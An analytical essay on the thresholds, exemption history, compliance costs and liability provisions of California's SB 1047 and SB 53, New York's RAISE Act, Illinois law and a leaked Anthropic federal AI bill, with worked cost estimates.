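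A compute-only test covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, because the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP while the cost of reaching it falls. The revenue test in SB 53 softens this by exempting smaller companies from most of the duties. But revenue is an imperfect measure of resources. An established company with $600 million in sales that trains one model for $69 million has the full list of duties, while a startup that raises $2 billion from investors, spends half of it on training and has nothing to sell yet has only the short list. SB 1047 would have done the reverse. The AI startup SSI shows that the second kind of company is plausible. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put its value at $32 billion. If SSI trained a model above 10^26 FLOP before it had much revenue, it would have relatively few duties under the state laws.

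### Who can move the thresholds

Opponents of a threshold often worry more about how officials will change it than about where it starts. Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset both FLOP figures by the start of 2027 and every year thereafter, with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had to target models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, and to consider how much computing had gone into models already identified as likely to cause it. It could have raised or lowered the FLOP figures. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that the agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would have changed only with inflation unless the legislature passed another law.

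Because a model was covered only if it met both tests, the fixed dollar amount limited what the agency could do. In the example with chips at $1 an hour, halving the compute threshold to 5×10^25 FLOP would bring in no new models, because a run of that size costs about $35 million and the $100 million test would still exempt it. Raising the threshold to 2×10^26 would release every model between 1.44×10^26 and the new threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, was "very confident" that 10^26 FLOP would cost less than $100 million by 2027, and concluded that the agency could in practice raise the thresholds but not lower them.

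That was a strong answer to startups that feared a regulator would gradually extend the bill to them. But the agency would also have had no power to cover a dangerous model that turned out to be cheap.

The later laws mostly leave it to legislators to change the thresholds. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions each year from 2027 and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature enacts them. The Illinois text requires the state's emergency management agency to include any recommended updates in an annual report, starting in 2029. New York gave somewhat more power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. The office can recommend amendments, but the act does not expressly let it rewrite the definition of a frontier model.

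SB 53 also requires the Department of Technology to consider in its review whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the question is to answer, and whether outsiders can check the answer. A FLOP count does well on all three, which helps explain why legislators keep using compute to set thresholds. A developer plans its computing budget in advance, but it can't know how useful a model will be to a would-be terrorist until it has trained and tested it.

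### Large models that are harmless

The claim that the bills impose no duties is true for the great majority of companies. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on the campaign site for the bill, described the developers it covered as "an extremely small set" and expected most AI startups to have few or no new duties. Mowshowitz told readers that the law did not apply to them "at all" if they would not spend $100 million on training a model or $10 million on fine-tuning one, apart from some whistleblower protections and the rules for large computing clusters. A company that builds a tutoring app on someone else's model trains nothing on that scale, so its share of *F*, the cost of unconditional duties in the cost formula, is close to zero.

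But these companies are exempt because they are small, whether or not the risks are speculative. A company that trains a model above the thresholds would have to comply even if a catastrophe were impossible, so the second premise of the no-burden argument, that harmless models trigger no duties, is false.

A large model can be harmless. SB 1047 applied to any "artificial intelligence model" above its threshold, regardless of purpose, so the developer of an enormous weather-forecasting model would have needed a safety protocol covering biological weapons. SB 53 excludes such models by limiting its definition to models that developers train on broad data, design for general output and can adapt to many tasks. It still covers general-purpose models that perform poorly, such as a chatbot trained with 10^26 FLOP that is worse than competitors' older ones.

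Supporters can reasonably defend the size test as a simple first filter that identifies the few companies that have to look for dangerous capabilities and exempts everyone else. It also places the expense on companies that can afford it. Even if complying cost a developer $2 million a year, that would be 2 percent of the cost of the cheapest training run that SB 1047 covered. This is a good argument that the burden is small and well placed, but not that it is zero.

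### Dangerous models that are small

Other critics, including Newsom, thought the thresholds protected people too little. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that SB 1047's requirements did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that its strict standards applied to even the basic functions of a large model. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and did not call the risks science fiction.

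His point about small models is hard to dispute, since a specialised biology model could be dangerous even if it was trained with a fraction of 10^26 FLOP, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less computing. His argument about settings is weaker for catastrophic risks. It makes sense for software that screens loan applications or reads X-rays, because the danger depends on where the software is used. But someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for help with a pathogen may be at home, which a regulator couldn't usefully classify as a high-risk setting.

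Newsom's objection also weakens the no-burden argument. The exemptions that keep a bill's costs low for startups also leave their models unexamined. A state that wanted to catch dangerous small models would have to lower the compute threshold or replace it with a test of capability, and either change would make many more companies at least find out whether the law applied to them.

SB 53, which Newsom did sign, kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold but required less of the companies above it. A California State Assembly committee analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The legislature acknowledged the gap Newsom had pointed out, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. It chose not to burden small companies for now, and accepted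 some risk in return.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The numbers in California's law became controversial in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

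Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge in Washington before it could block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would check the models and report any imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted.

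TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocked the cut-offs, joking that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths apparently weren't a problem. The same joke could be made about any threshold, and it is a little unfair, because nobody can tell from examining an unreleased model whether a disaster would kill 49 people or 51. Under Anthropic's draft, though, that uncertainty would help the developer. California uses nearly the same figures to describe the risks a company has to assess and disclose, while the draft would require the government to prove them in court before it could act, and a company's lawyers could contest every part of the estimate.

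Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. According to CFO Dive, that bill would let Commerce suspend or restrict a model after making a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", so, like the draft, it requires a catastrophe to be imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticized the bill for letting the government see a lot but "still only act on large events". Three of the bill's four triggers for reporting an incident require no harm. The main difference from the draft on blocking a model is that Commerce could make the decision itself.

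Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. Hashim also objected that the draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 1047 and was by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

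The blocking power in this draft comes closer than anything in the state laws to supporting the no-burden argument. If the catastrophes are fictional, Commerce will never have a case to bring, and the power will burden developers very little, though they would still have to go through the evaluations. But if the risk is real, a power that stays unused until more than 50 casualties are imminent may come too late, particularly if the developer has already released or lost the model's weights.

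Anthropic defended the draft at first. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" and said they reflected a framework the company had been promoting to federal and state lawmakers since June. By 20 October the company was "on the defensive", according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). It told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. According to Stanciuc, the promised revision concerned which state laws the bill would override, not the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion.

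## Duties that apply even to harmless models, and what they cost

Until June 2024, SB 1047 contained a limited duty exemption that made the no-burden argument nearly true. It freed developers from most of the bill's duties for a covered model once they had shown that the model lacked "hazardous capabilities", the bill's term at that stage for the ability to help cause a critical harm. If frontier models were as harmless as the critics thought, their developers could have avoided most of the duties by testing the models and filing some paperwork. The legislature removed the exemption that summer, and the later state laws did not restore it.

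### How the exemption worked

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who thought the bill "pretty good and reasonable", explained the exemption in *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post. A company at the frontier would have gone through four steps:

1. Before training, it wrote a safety protocol that named the tests it would run, protected the model against theft and made sure it could shut the model down.
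2. It trained the model and ran the tests.
3. If the tests found no hazardous capability, it certified this to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, and described its methods and results.
4. The remaining duties then fell away. (If the tests did find something, the company had to keep its safeguards and take further precautions before release.)

A company behind the frontier could skip most of this. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) let a developer claim the exemption before training if its new model would be no more capable than one that already had an exemption. The developer could also compare its model with one too small for the bill to cover, if that smaller model "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". For example, a leading company might test its model thoroughly, find nothing hazardous and claim an exemption. A rival planning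 a model no more capable a year later could cite that exemption, sign a certification under penalty of perjury and start training. Greenblatt guessed that perhaps three companies would ever have to make the case from scratch. He also expected exemptions to be common, because he doubted that the first models above the compute threshold would be dangerous.

The bill was fairly forgiving of mistakes. A developer that wrongly but in good faith claimed the exemption before training stayed within the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it had met the full duties. A developer that made no such report was still bound by its duties if it had wrongly judged the model safe by overlooking a danger that a recognised standards body or another developer of a comparable model had already identified.

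For a harmless model behind the frontier, *F*, the cost of unconditional duties, would therefore have been little more than the cost of completing a form and making the judgement behind it. There might also have been a filing fee, since the Division could charge developers for its running costs. For a harmless model at the frontier, *F* would have included the cost of the protocol, the security and the tests, but little else.

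Greenblatt read the bill as imposing no requirements on exempt models, but the 5 June text still imposed a few. The developer of an exempt model had to publish a price list if it sold access, re-evaluate its precautions periodically and report certain kinds of incident. The standard for exemption was also demanding, because the developer needed reasonable assurance that the model would not "come close" to a hazardous capability even after other people had modified it. Still, every later version of the bill required more of developers whose models were safe.

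### How the exemption disappeared

The exemption ended at a hearing of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection on 18 June 2024. The committee's analysis for that hearing, *SB 1047* (2024), proposed abolishing the exemption and gave two reasons.

The committee took one reason from the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. The Chamber had complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer had to decide before training whether its model was safe, but could not decide without testing it or test it without training it. The 5 June text does not support this. Under it, a developer "may" claim the exemption before training, and one that could not was free to train under a safety protocol, test the model and claim the exemption afterwards. The committee's analysis described only the first route. The Chamber had a better point about a different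 clause, which barred developers from starting training if an unreasonable risk remained. That risk is hard to judge for a model that does not exist yet, but the committee could have dropped the clause and kept the exemption.

The other reason, the committee's own, was that the bill presumed advanced models to be inherently risky above a certain amount of compute, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". One page earlier in the same analysis, the committee had written that models trained with 10^26 FLOP "may end up being completely harmless", and that in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously. Its solution was to let a state agency adjust the compute threshold. But raising the threshold exempts every model below it, including any dangerous ones, while the exemption covered only models that had passed a test or were no more capable than one that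 had.

Wiener accepted the change at the hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The change removed the most risk-based part of the bill, and the Chamber's catch-22 argument had helped bring it about. The Chamber's representative, Ronak Daylami, thanked the committee for a clearer list of requirements but remained strongly opposed. She objected that developers might have to be able to shut down even uses of a model that were not dangerous, and said, "This is not a risk-based approach."

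In a comment added to his post, Greenblatt wrote that removing the exemption "probably makes compliance notably more expensive while not improving safety". A developer behind the frontier could still argue that its model was too weak to be dangerous, but succeeding would no longer exempt it from the bill's duties. Greenblatt had earlier written that he would oppose the bill if developers could not rely on the exemption for clearly safe models. After the removal he was less sure about the bill, but still thought it probably did more good than harm. Less than two weeks before the hearing, Zvi Mowshowitz had written in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the exemption did "an excellent job" of handling false positives, meaning harmless models that the bill would otherwise treat as dangerous. He also complained that people had "willfully misrepresented" it.

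The bill texts support Greenblatt's point about cost. The amendments that abolished the exemption also required outside audits from 2028, and the final bill moved that date up to 2026. A harmless model therefore went from needing one round of tests and paperwork to incurring costs every year.

Greenblatt's claim that removing the exemption did not improve safety is weaker. Tests can miss a capability that users discover later, for instance by connecting the model to new tools. An exempt developer would have had few safeguards in place at that point, while the final bill required every covered developer to maintain safeguards and re-evaluate them each year. Removing the exemption therefore gave some protection against mistaken tests. How much depends on how often the tests are wrong, which neither Greenblatt nor the committee estimated.

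### What the final bill and the later laws require

In the form that both houses passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required the developer of any covered model to:

- write a safety protocol, publish it with redactions and review it every year;
- protect the model against theft and misuse, and keep the ability to shut down every copy under its control;
- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them;
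- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the report;
- send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours;
- tell staff about their rights as whistleblowers and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

All of these duties are unconditional, but some would cost less for a harmless model. The security measures had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", so a developer whose model posed little risk could spend less on them. The compliance statement had to describe the harms the model might cause, and that part would be short for a harmless model. Mowshowitz thought most of the statement would be easy to assemble from work the developer had already done.

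The audit would shrink much less, because the auditor's job was to check whether the developer had carried out its duties, and those duties were the same whatever the model could do. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called the audit the first requirement that someone might reasonably say "imposes real costs" that were not otherwise necessary.

The later laws require less. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026), requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish a report for each new frontier model. They must also protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. It does not require an audit, a signed compliance statement or the ability to shut a model down. New York's amended RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties, but incidents must be reported within 72 hours. Illinois also requires an outside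 audit. Under any of these laws, a developer whose model turns out to be harmless will have no catastrophes to report, but it will still have had to write and publish its safety framework and model reports.

### Three weak ways of estimating the cost

The most detailed estimate of the work involved comes from an opponent of the RAISE Act. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), a City Journal op-ed that the American Enterprise Institute also carries, the author gave several leading AI models the text of the bill and asked each how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each year after that. At about 2,000 working hours a year per person, the first year would require about half to one and a half full-time employees.

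There are reasons to distrust these figures. They are language models' estimates based on the text of a bill, without any company's records of time spent on compliance. The highest estimate for later years was nearly six times the lowest. The author took that spread as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be in practice, but it might only show that language models are bad at estimating compliance costs. In earlier work he had compared such estimates with official projections for three other AI bills and found that the two were often similar, though the models' estimates were higher for later years. He also concluded that official projections "may be overly optimistic", so agreement with them is only limited evidence that the estimates are accurate. The estimate also covers the June 2025 committee draft, which included regular outside audits and five years of record-keeping. New York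 has since moved its law much closer to California's.

One point in the method's favour is that the author had no reason to look for a low number. He thinks supporters of such bills underestimate compliance costs, yet he still estimated roughly one employee.

Mowshowitz set up a prediction market on the price of an audit on Manifold, a site where people bet, mostly with play money, on whether something will happen, and the odds serve as a forecast. The market gave an 81 percent chance that a company could get an audit for less than $500,000 if SB 1047 became law. He called it "very lightly traded", which means that a few people's opinions could have set the odds. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no SB 1047 audit ever took place and the forecast was never tested. The forecast also covered only the price of the cheapest audit available, not the time a company's own staff would spend answering the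 auditor's questions.

By the same reasoning, Mowshowitz thought audits were highly unlikely to cost more than 1 percent of what a company spent on computing to train the model. That is about right for the cheapest models the bill covered, which took $100 million of computing to train, if they did not stay in use for long. Two yearly audits at $500,000 each would come to exactly 1 percent of that amount, and a third would bring the total above 1 percent.

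Legislatures produce a third kind of estimate, the fiscal analysis, which in California covers what a bill will cost the state rather than companies. These costs include the salaries of the officials who will read the reports. Under "fiscal effect", the privacy committee's analysis of SB 1047 recorded only that the bill was "keyed fiscal", which meant that an appropriations committee would have to look at it. The state's costs affect *F* only when the state passes them on to companies through fees, as the June version of SB 1047 allowed.

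Actual spending under SB 53 would be better evidence than any of this, but the law doesn't require companies to disclose it. They must publish their safety frameworks, so much of the compliance work from the law's first year is public, but they don't have to say what that work cost. The fate of state bills offers some indirect evidence. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the stricter bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. Such modest laws should be cheap to comply with, though this is inferred from their contents rather than from spending data.

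### Adding up the cost

Even weak estimates can show whether the cost is nearer to $1 million or $100 million. The hours need a wage, and $150 an hour is a reasonable assumption for a mix of engineers, lawyers and compliance staff, with benefits and overheads included. The first year's work then costs between $160,500 and $421,500. Adding $500,000 for an audit gives:

*low estimate: 1,070 × $150 + $500,000 = $660,500*

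*high estimate: 2,810 × $150 + $500,000 = $921,500*

The first-year total is between 0.66 and 0.92 percent of $100 million, the cost of the cheapest training run that SB 1047 covered. In later years the total falls to between $542,000 and $740,000. Even if the company paid outside lawyers $500 an hour for all the work, the high estimate for the first year would rise only to about $1.9 million, which is 1.9 percent of a $100 million training run and 0.19 percent of a $1 billion one.

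These figures come from different bills, so the total does not describe any existing law. The hours are for a draft of the RAISE Act, the audit price is for SB 1047, and the wage is an assumption. The total could be slightly too high, because the hours may already include some staff time spent on audits. It could also be much too low, because staff hours leave out computing for safety tests and the fees of outside specialists, such as biologists who check whether a model gives useful advice about pathogens. The total covers only *F*, so it leaves out what developers or their customers lose if a law makes developers more cautious than necessary.

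A law pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by more than its cost divided by the harm. With the high estimate and SB 1047's minimum harm of $500 million, the sum for one company is:

*$921,500 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.0018*

The law would therefore have to cut the yearly chance of such a disaster by about 0.18 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 540. Any company the law covers could cause such a disaster, so the companies' costs have to be added together. The table shows the result for one company and for five, using the high estimate.

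| Harm prevented | Cut in yearly chance needed, one company | Cut needed, five companies |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.18 percentage points | 0.92 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 0.09 percentage points | 0.46 percentage points |
| $50 billion | 0.002 percentage points | 0.009 percentage points |

Whether a cut of 0.92 points is plausible depends on how large the chance was to begin with. If it is 1 percent a year, the law would have to prevent 92 percent of these disasters, and it is hard to believe that a safety protocol and an audit could do that. At 5 percent a year, the law would have to prevent about 18 percent of them, which is more believable. For a $50 billion disaster with a 1 percent yearly chance, preventing fewer than one in a hundred would be enough. The case for the law therefore depends mostly on disasters far above the legal minimum. (Deaths count as well. US regulators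 commonly value preventing one at somewhat over $10 million, so even 50 deaths add more than $500 million to the harm.)

Someone who is sure that the risks are fictional will see the whole cost as waste. On these figures, that is about $4.6 million in the first year across five companies, each of which spends at least $100 million on a single training run. A sceptic can fairly object to that, but the sum is small, which weakens the claim that such a law would cripple the industry. Even if the true cost were ten times the estimate, each company's compliance work would come to about 9 percent of a $100 million training run.

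### Work that developers had already promised

Supporters also thought the cost was small because the companies had already agreed to do the work. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and assess their models for severe risks. Wiener told the June hearing that safety evaluation was something "the large labs all say that they are doing or intend to do". Ari Kagan of Economic Security California Action, a co-sponsor, said that Google, Meta and OpenAI had promised action similar to what the bill required. The committee's analysis called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they resembled procedures that developers already claimed to follow. Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who wrote the RAISE Act, told the IAPP that his bill held companies to "even less than what they promised".

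If this is right, the relevant cost is only what the law adds to what companies would spend anyway. Suppose a company already does 70 percent of the work. Then only 843 of the 2,810 hours in the high estimate are new, and the added labor cost falls from $421,500 to about $126,000. But companies did not promise in Seoul to have their compliance with a Californian statute audited every year, so the $500,000 audit cost remains, and the added cost under SB 1047 is still about $626,000. The reply is more persuasive for SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, which do not require an audit.

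Supporters also gave a reason for not relying on companies' promises, which is in some tension with the claim that companies are already doing the work. Wiener said that nobody knew who would be running these companies in five years or what profit pressure they would face. Bores said that some companies' behaviour already "didn't add up to those commitments". A company that has been breaking its promises will have to start doing the work, so all of its compliance costs will be new.

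The two claims can be reconciled if they apply to different companies. The law costs little for a company that keeps its promises, and changes little about what it does. It costs more for companies that would have cut corners, and most of the extra safety comes from them. Kagan argued similarly for the bill, saying that relying on promises alone would punish responsible companies, which would fall behind in a race, and that legislation would put competitors on an equal footing. This is a sensible case for a law, but it assumes that the law imposes real costs on some companies.

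Industry groups replied that a legal duty takes more work than a promise to do the same thing. A company that runs a safety test for its own purposes can stop when its engineers are satisfied. Under SB 1047 it would also have had to record the test so that outsiders could repeat it, keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years, and have a senior officer sign a statement about it. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, told New York's legislative leaders that the RAISE Act would add "layers of busy work" without clear standards for what was good enough, and would distract from the safety work companies already did. Some of this is probably true of any law that makes companies prove what they have done. But Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025) that the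 few startups with nine-figure computing budgets "can probably afford to write down and follow a safety plan".

### The cost of overlapping state laws

Complying with one state's AI law may cost little, but complying with fifty may be expensive. Most industry complaints about cost now concern this "patchwork" more than any single statute. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (October 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, assessed Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed federal framework for frontier AI. He argued that a federal law could help consumers and industry only if it overrode state laws, because a patchwork had proved "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" for other digital technologies. The R Street Institute had warned earlier, in *Congress has fresh chance to address AI governance*, that if Congress did nothing, 2026 would bring "even more confusing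 and costly regulations" from the states.

How much a patchwork costs depends on how different the laws are. If *n* states each pass a law that would cost *F* by itself, and a share *d* of the work has to be done again for each additional state, the total is:

*F × (1 + d × (n − 1))*

At the high estimate of $421,500 for staff time, complying with three states' laws would cost about $506,000 if the laws are near copies and each additional state requires repeating only a tenth of the work. If the laws have nothing in common, the total would be about $1.26 million. For all fifty states, it would be about $2.5 million with near copies and $21 million with unrelated laws.

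So far, the frontier AI laws look much more like copies of one another than a patchwork. In June 2025, before any of them existed, Salib predicted that other states might follow the first one, since copying a law is easier than writing an incompatible one. New York and Illinois later adopted California's definitions. The August 2026 Fortune commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* says that the worry about a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" and that the states that have acted are setting national standards in practice.

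The state laws are not identical, however. A company may have to report the same serious incident to one agency in New York within 72 hours and to another in California within 15 days, and only Illinois requires an audit. The R Street Institute's warning also covers state AI laws of every kind, many of which have nothing to do with catastrophic risk. A company that has to follow dozens of rules on chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes may reasonably object to one more, but the frontier laws account for only a small part of that burden.

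A federal law could remove the duplication. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026, would restrict state legislation for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also create federal requirements for transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, along with independent organisations to verify what developers do. Companies could then do the work once instead of three times, but developers of harmless models would still have to do it.

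## Liability for catastrophes that may never happen

A developer pays for tests and audits whether or not its model is dangerous, but it normally pays damages only after someone gets hurt. The no-burden argument is therefore most plausible for liability, since developers would seem to owe nothing if no model ever causes a catastrophe. Whether this holds for SB 1047 depends on what the bill would have made developers liable for and how much of that liability they already had.

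### What negligence law already covered

When someone causes harm through carelessness, the victim usually sues for negligence and has to prove four things:

- duty: the defendant had an obligation to be careful about people in the victim's position;
- breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken;
- causation: the carelessness brought about the harm;
- damage: the victim suffered a loss for which courts award money.

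Suppose a company releases a model despite its own testers' warning that it will write working attacks on hospital equipment. Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital, and a patient dies. The family would argue that the company owed patients a duty of care, breached it by ignoring its testers, and caused damage, the patient's death, because the criminals could not have managed the attack without the model.

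A California State Assembly committee analysis quotes the state's general rule, which makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill". This rule is the basis for Wiener's point that existing law already let more people sue, and over smaller losses, than his bill would. Gary Marcus's *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* quotes Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, who similarly thought SB 1047 mostly clarified what was probably already the law on liability. He thought this was useful because the law can't deter people who don't know it applies to them.

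Wiener was right about who could sue and for how much, but he made existing law sound more settled than it was. It was unclear whether AI developers had a legal duty to prevent catastrophic misuse. Most of the catastrophes in the bill would involve a criminal's deliberate act, and courts are often reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime. In a letter to the legislature in July 2024, Anthropic (2024) gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. No court would blame the laptop's manufacturer, which had no realistic way to prevent it. Anthropic argued that AI developers, by contrast, owe a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it, because they can train a model to refuse. That is a good argument, but before the bill a developer could have contested it in court. Anthropic described the bill as "strengthening and clarifying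 existing tort law", and Wiener's comparison omits the strengthening.

The final text that the California Legislature passed also gave the state several tools that an injured person suing for negligence would not have had. The attorney general could have sought civil penalties, which go to the state on top of any damages, and could have asked for a court order before anyone was hurt. The text would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers. A court could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability unreasonably. Every covered developer would have had to produce a safety protocol, test records and audit reports, which would have been useful to someone trying to prove negligence.

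SB 1047 would probably have helped private plaintiffs too. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant's violation of a safety law causes the kind of injury the law is meant to prevent. Only the attorney general could have sued under the bill, but it left other laws in force, so victims could have cited a developer's violation in their own lawsuits.

### How the August amendments changed enforcement

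SB 1047's enforcement provisions changed substantially in the bill's last months. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the June hearing, describes the earlier scheme. The main amendments followed in August, and Nathan Calvin explained them for the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| | June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
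|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Link between model and harm | Caused or enabled | Caused or materially enabled |
| Civil penalty | Up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, then up to 30 percent for later violations; no harm needed | Up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, then up to 30 percent; only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
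| Court orders | Only in response to harm or an imminent risk; could include deleting the model | No condition of harm in the bill; no mention of deletion |

"Reasonable assurance" was less strict than critics feared, since the June text defined it as less than "full certainty or practical certainty". But it depended on whether there were good grounds to believe the model was safe, while reasonable care depends on the developer's conduct. A company that did everything a prudent developer would do but still wasn't sure its model was safe might have passed the care test and failed the assurance test. Under the final text, courts were to consider four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with other developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

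"Materially" was a smaller change. Mowshowitz took it to mean that the model's contribution had to be significant and make a difference to the outcome, and thought courts would probably have read the bill that way anyway. A commenter on Marcus's post found the word too vague to help, and asked whether computers' role in enabling the Manhattan Project was "material". The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. According to Calvin, the exclusion wouldn't cover a model that pieced together a bioweapon from obscure virology papers, because an ordinary person couldn't do that.

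As the bill stood in June, the state could fine a developer that had hurt nobody, but could get a court order only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The final text required harm or an imminent threat for a fine and dropped the condition on court orders. Calvin said the bill didn't need to repeat that condition because California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

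### Liability for smaller harms

Supporters and journalists often said that the bill made developers liable if a model caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Some close readers noticed that the penalty clause had no such minimum and applied to any violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft. Even Mowshowitz, who worked through the whole bill, wrote in one summary that a fine required a critical harm and in another that it required only that "harm results".

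Under the bill, the state could arguably fine a developer whose carelessness about catastrophe caused a much smaller harm. Some thought a catastrophe was required for a fine, because the state could fine a developer only for a violation, and the bill's duties were about preventing critical harms, so the developer had to be careless about catastrophe in particular. But suppose a developer neglects the security measures the bill required, and thieves steal its model and use it to empty one small firm's bank account. The neglect is a violation, and the state could argue that it caused a theft. On a literal reading, the stolen model might itself be the stolen property.

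A court might well have rejected the broader reading of the penalty clause. Under negligence law, defendants are usually liable only for the kind of harm that made their conduct careless in the first place, and a judge could have read the clause the same way. Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court will decide the point. Had it become law, a developer's lawyers would have had to plan for both readings. Under the broader one, a company that was certain AI would never cause a catastrophe could still have faced a $10 million fine on a $100 million model.

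### Anthropic's objection to enforcement before harm

Anthropic took the risks seriously but declined, in a July letter, to support the version of the bill then before the legislature, mainly because the state could seek large penalties when no harm had occurred. The company thought such penalties might suit an industry with established methods, but best practices in AI safety were still being researched. The company said its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product launch. A state agency with no experience of building such models could easily require the wrong precautions.

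Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. A developer would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state would do little more than enforce honesty and step in against imminent catastrophic risks. After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practice and the shortcoming had materially contributed to the catastrophe.

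The letter recommended this scheme to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could skip precautions against dangers they didn't believe in, "at their own peril". This is close to the no-burden argument, but used to design a law rather than to answer critics. A sceptical company would pay to write a short protocol and, if it was right about the risks, for very little else. An obvious weakness is that a sceptical company that turns out to be wrong will have taken no precautions.

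Anthropic got about half of what it wanted. The amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, limited penalties in cases where no harm had yet occurred, dropped the perjury provision, and made the quality of a developer's protocol a factor in judging whether it had taken reasonable care. They kept the rules for cloud providers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic wanted to extend to 15 days. They also kept the clause on "other grave harms", which the company considered vague.

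Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain, in a 21 August letter to Newsom from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. One remaining worry was that the attorney general could still seek injunctions before any harm occurred, which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach". The concern is reasonable, because an injunction can cost a developer more than a fine. If a court keeps a model that brings in $1 billion a year off the market for three months, its developer loses about $250 million in sales. The high bar that Calvin described makes such an order unlikely, but a developer facing one could not get it dismissed just by pointing out that nobody had been hurt.

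### The expected cost for a $100 million model

For a model that cost $100 million in computing to train, the maximum penalty is $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Suppose that the model causes a disaster at the bill's minimum of $500 million, that the developer has to pay for all of it, and that the chance of this is one in a thousand each year. The expected yearly cost is:

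*0.001 × ($500 million + $10 million) = $510,000*

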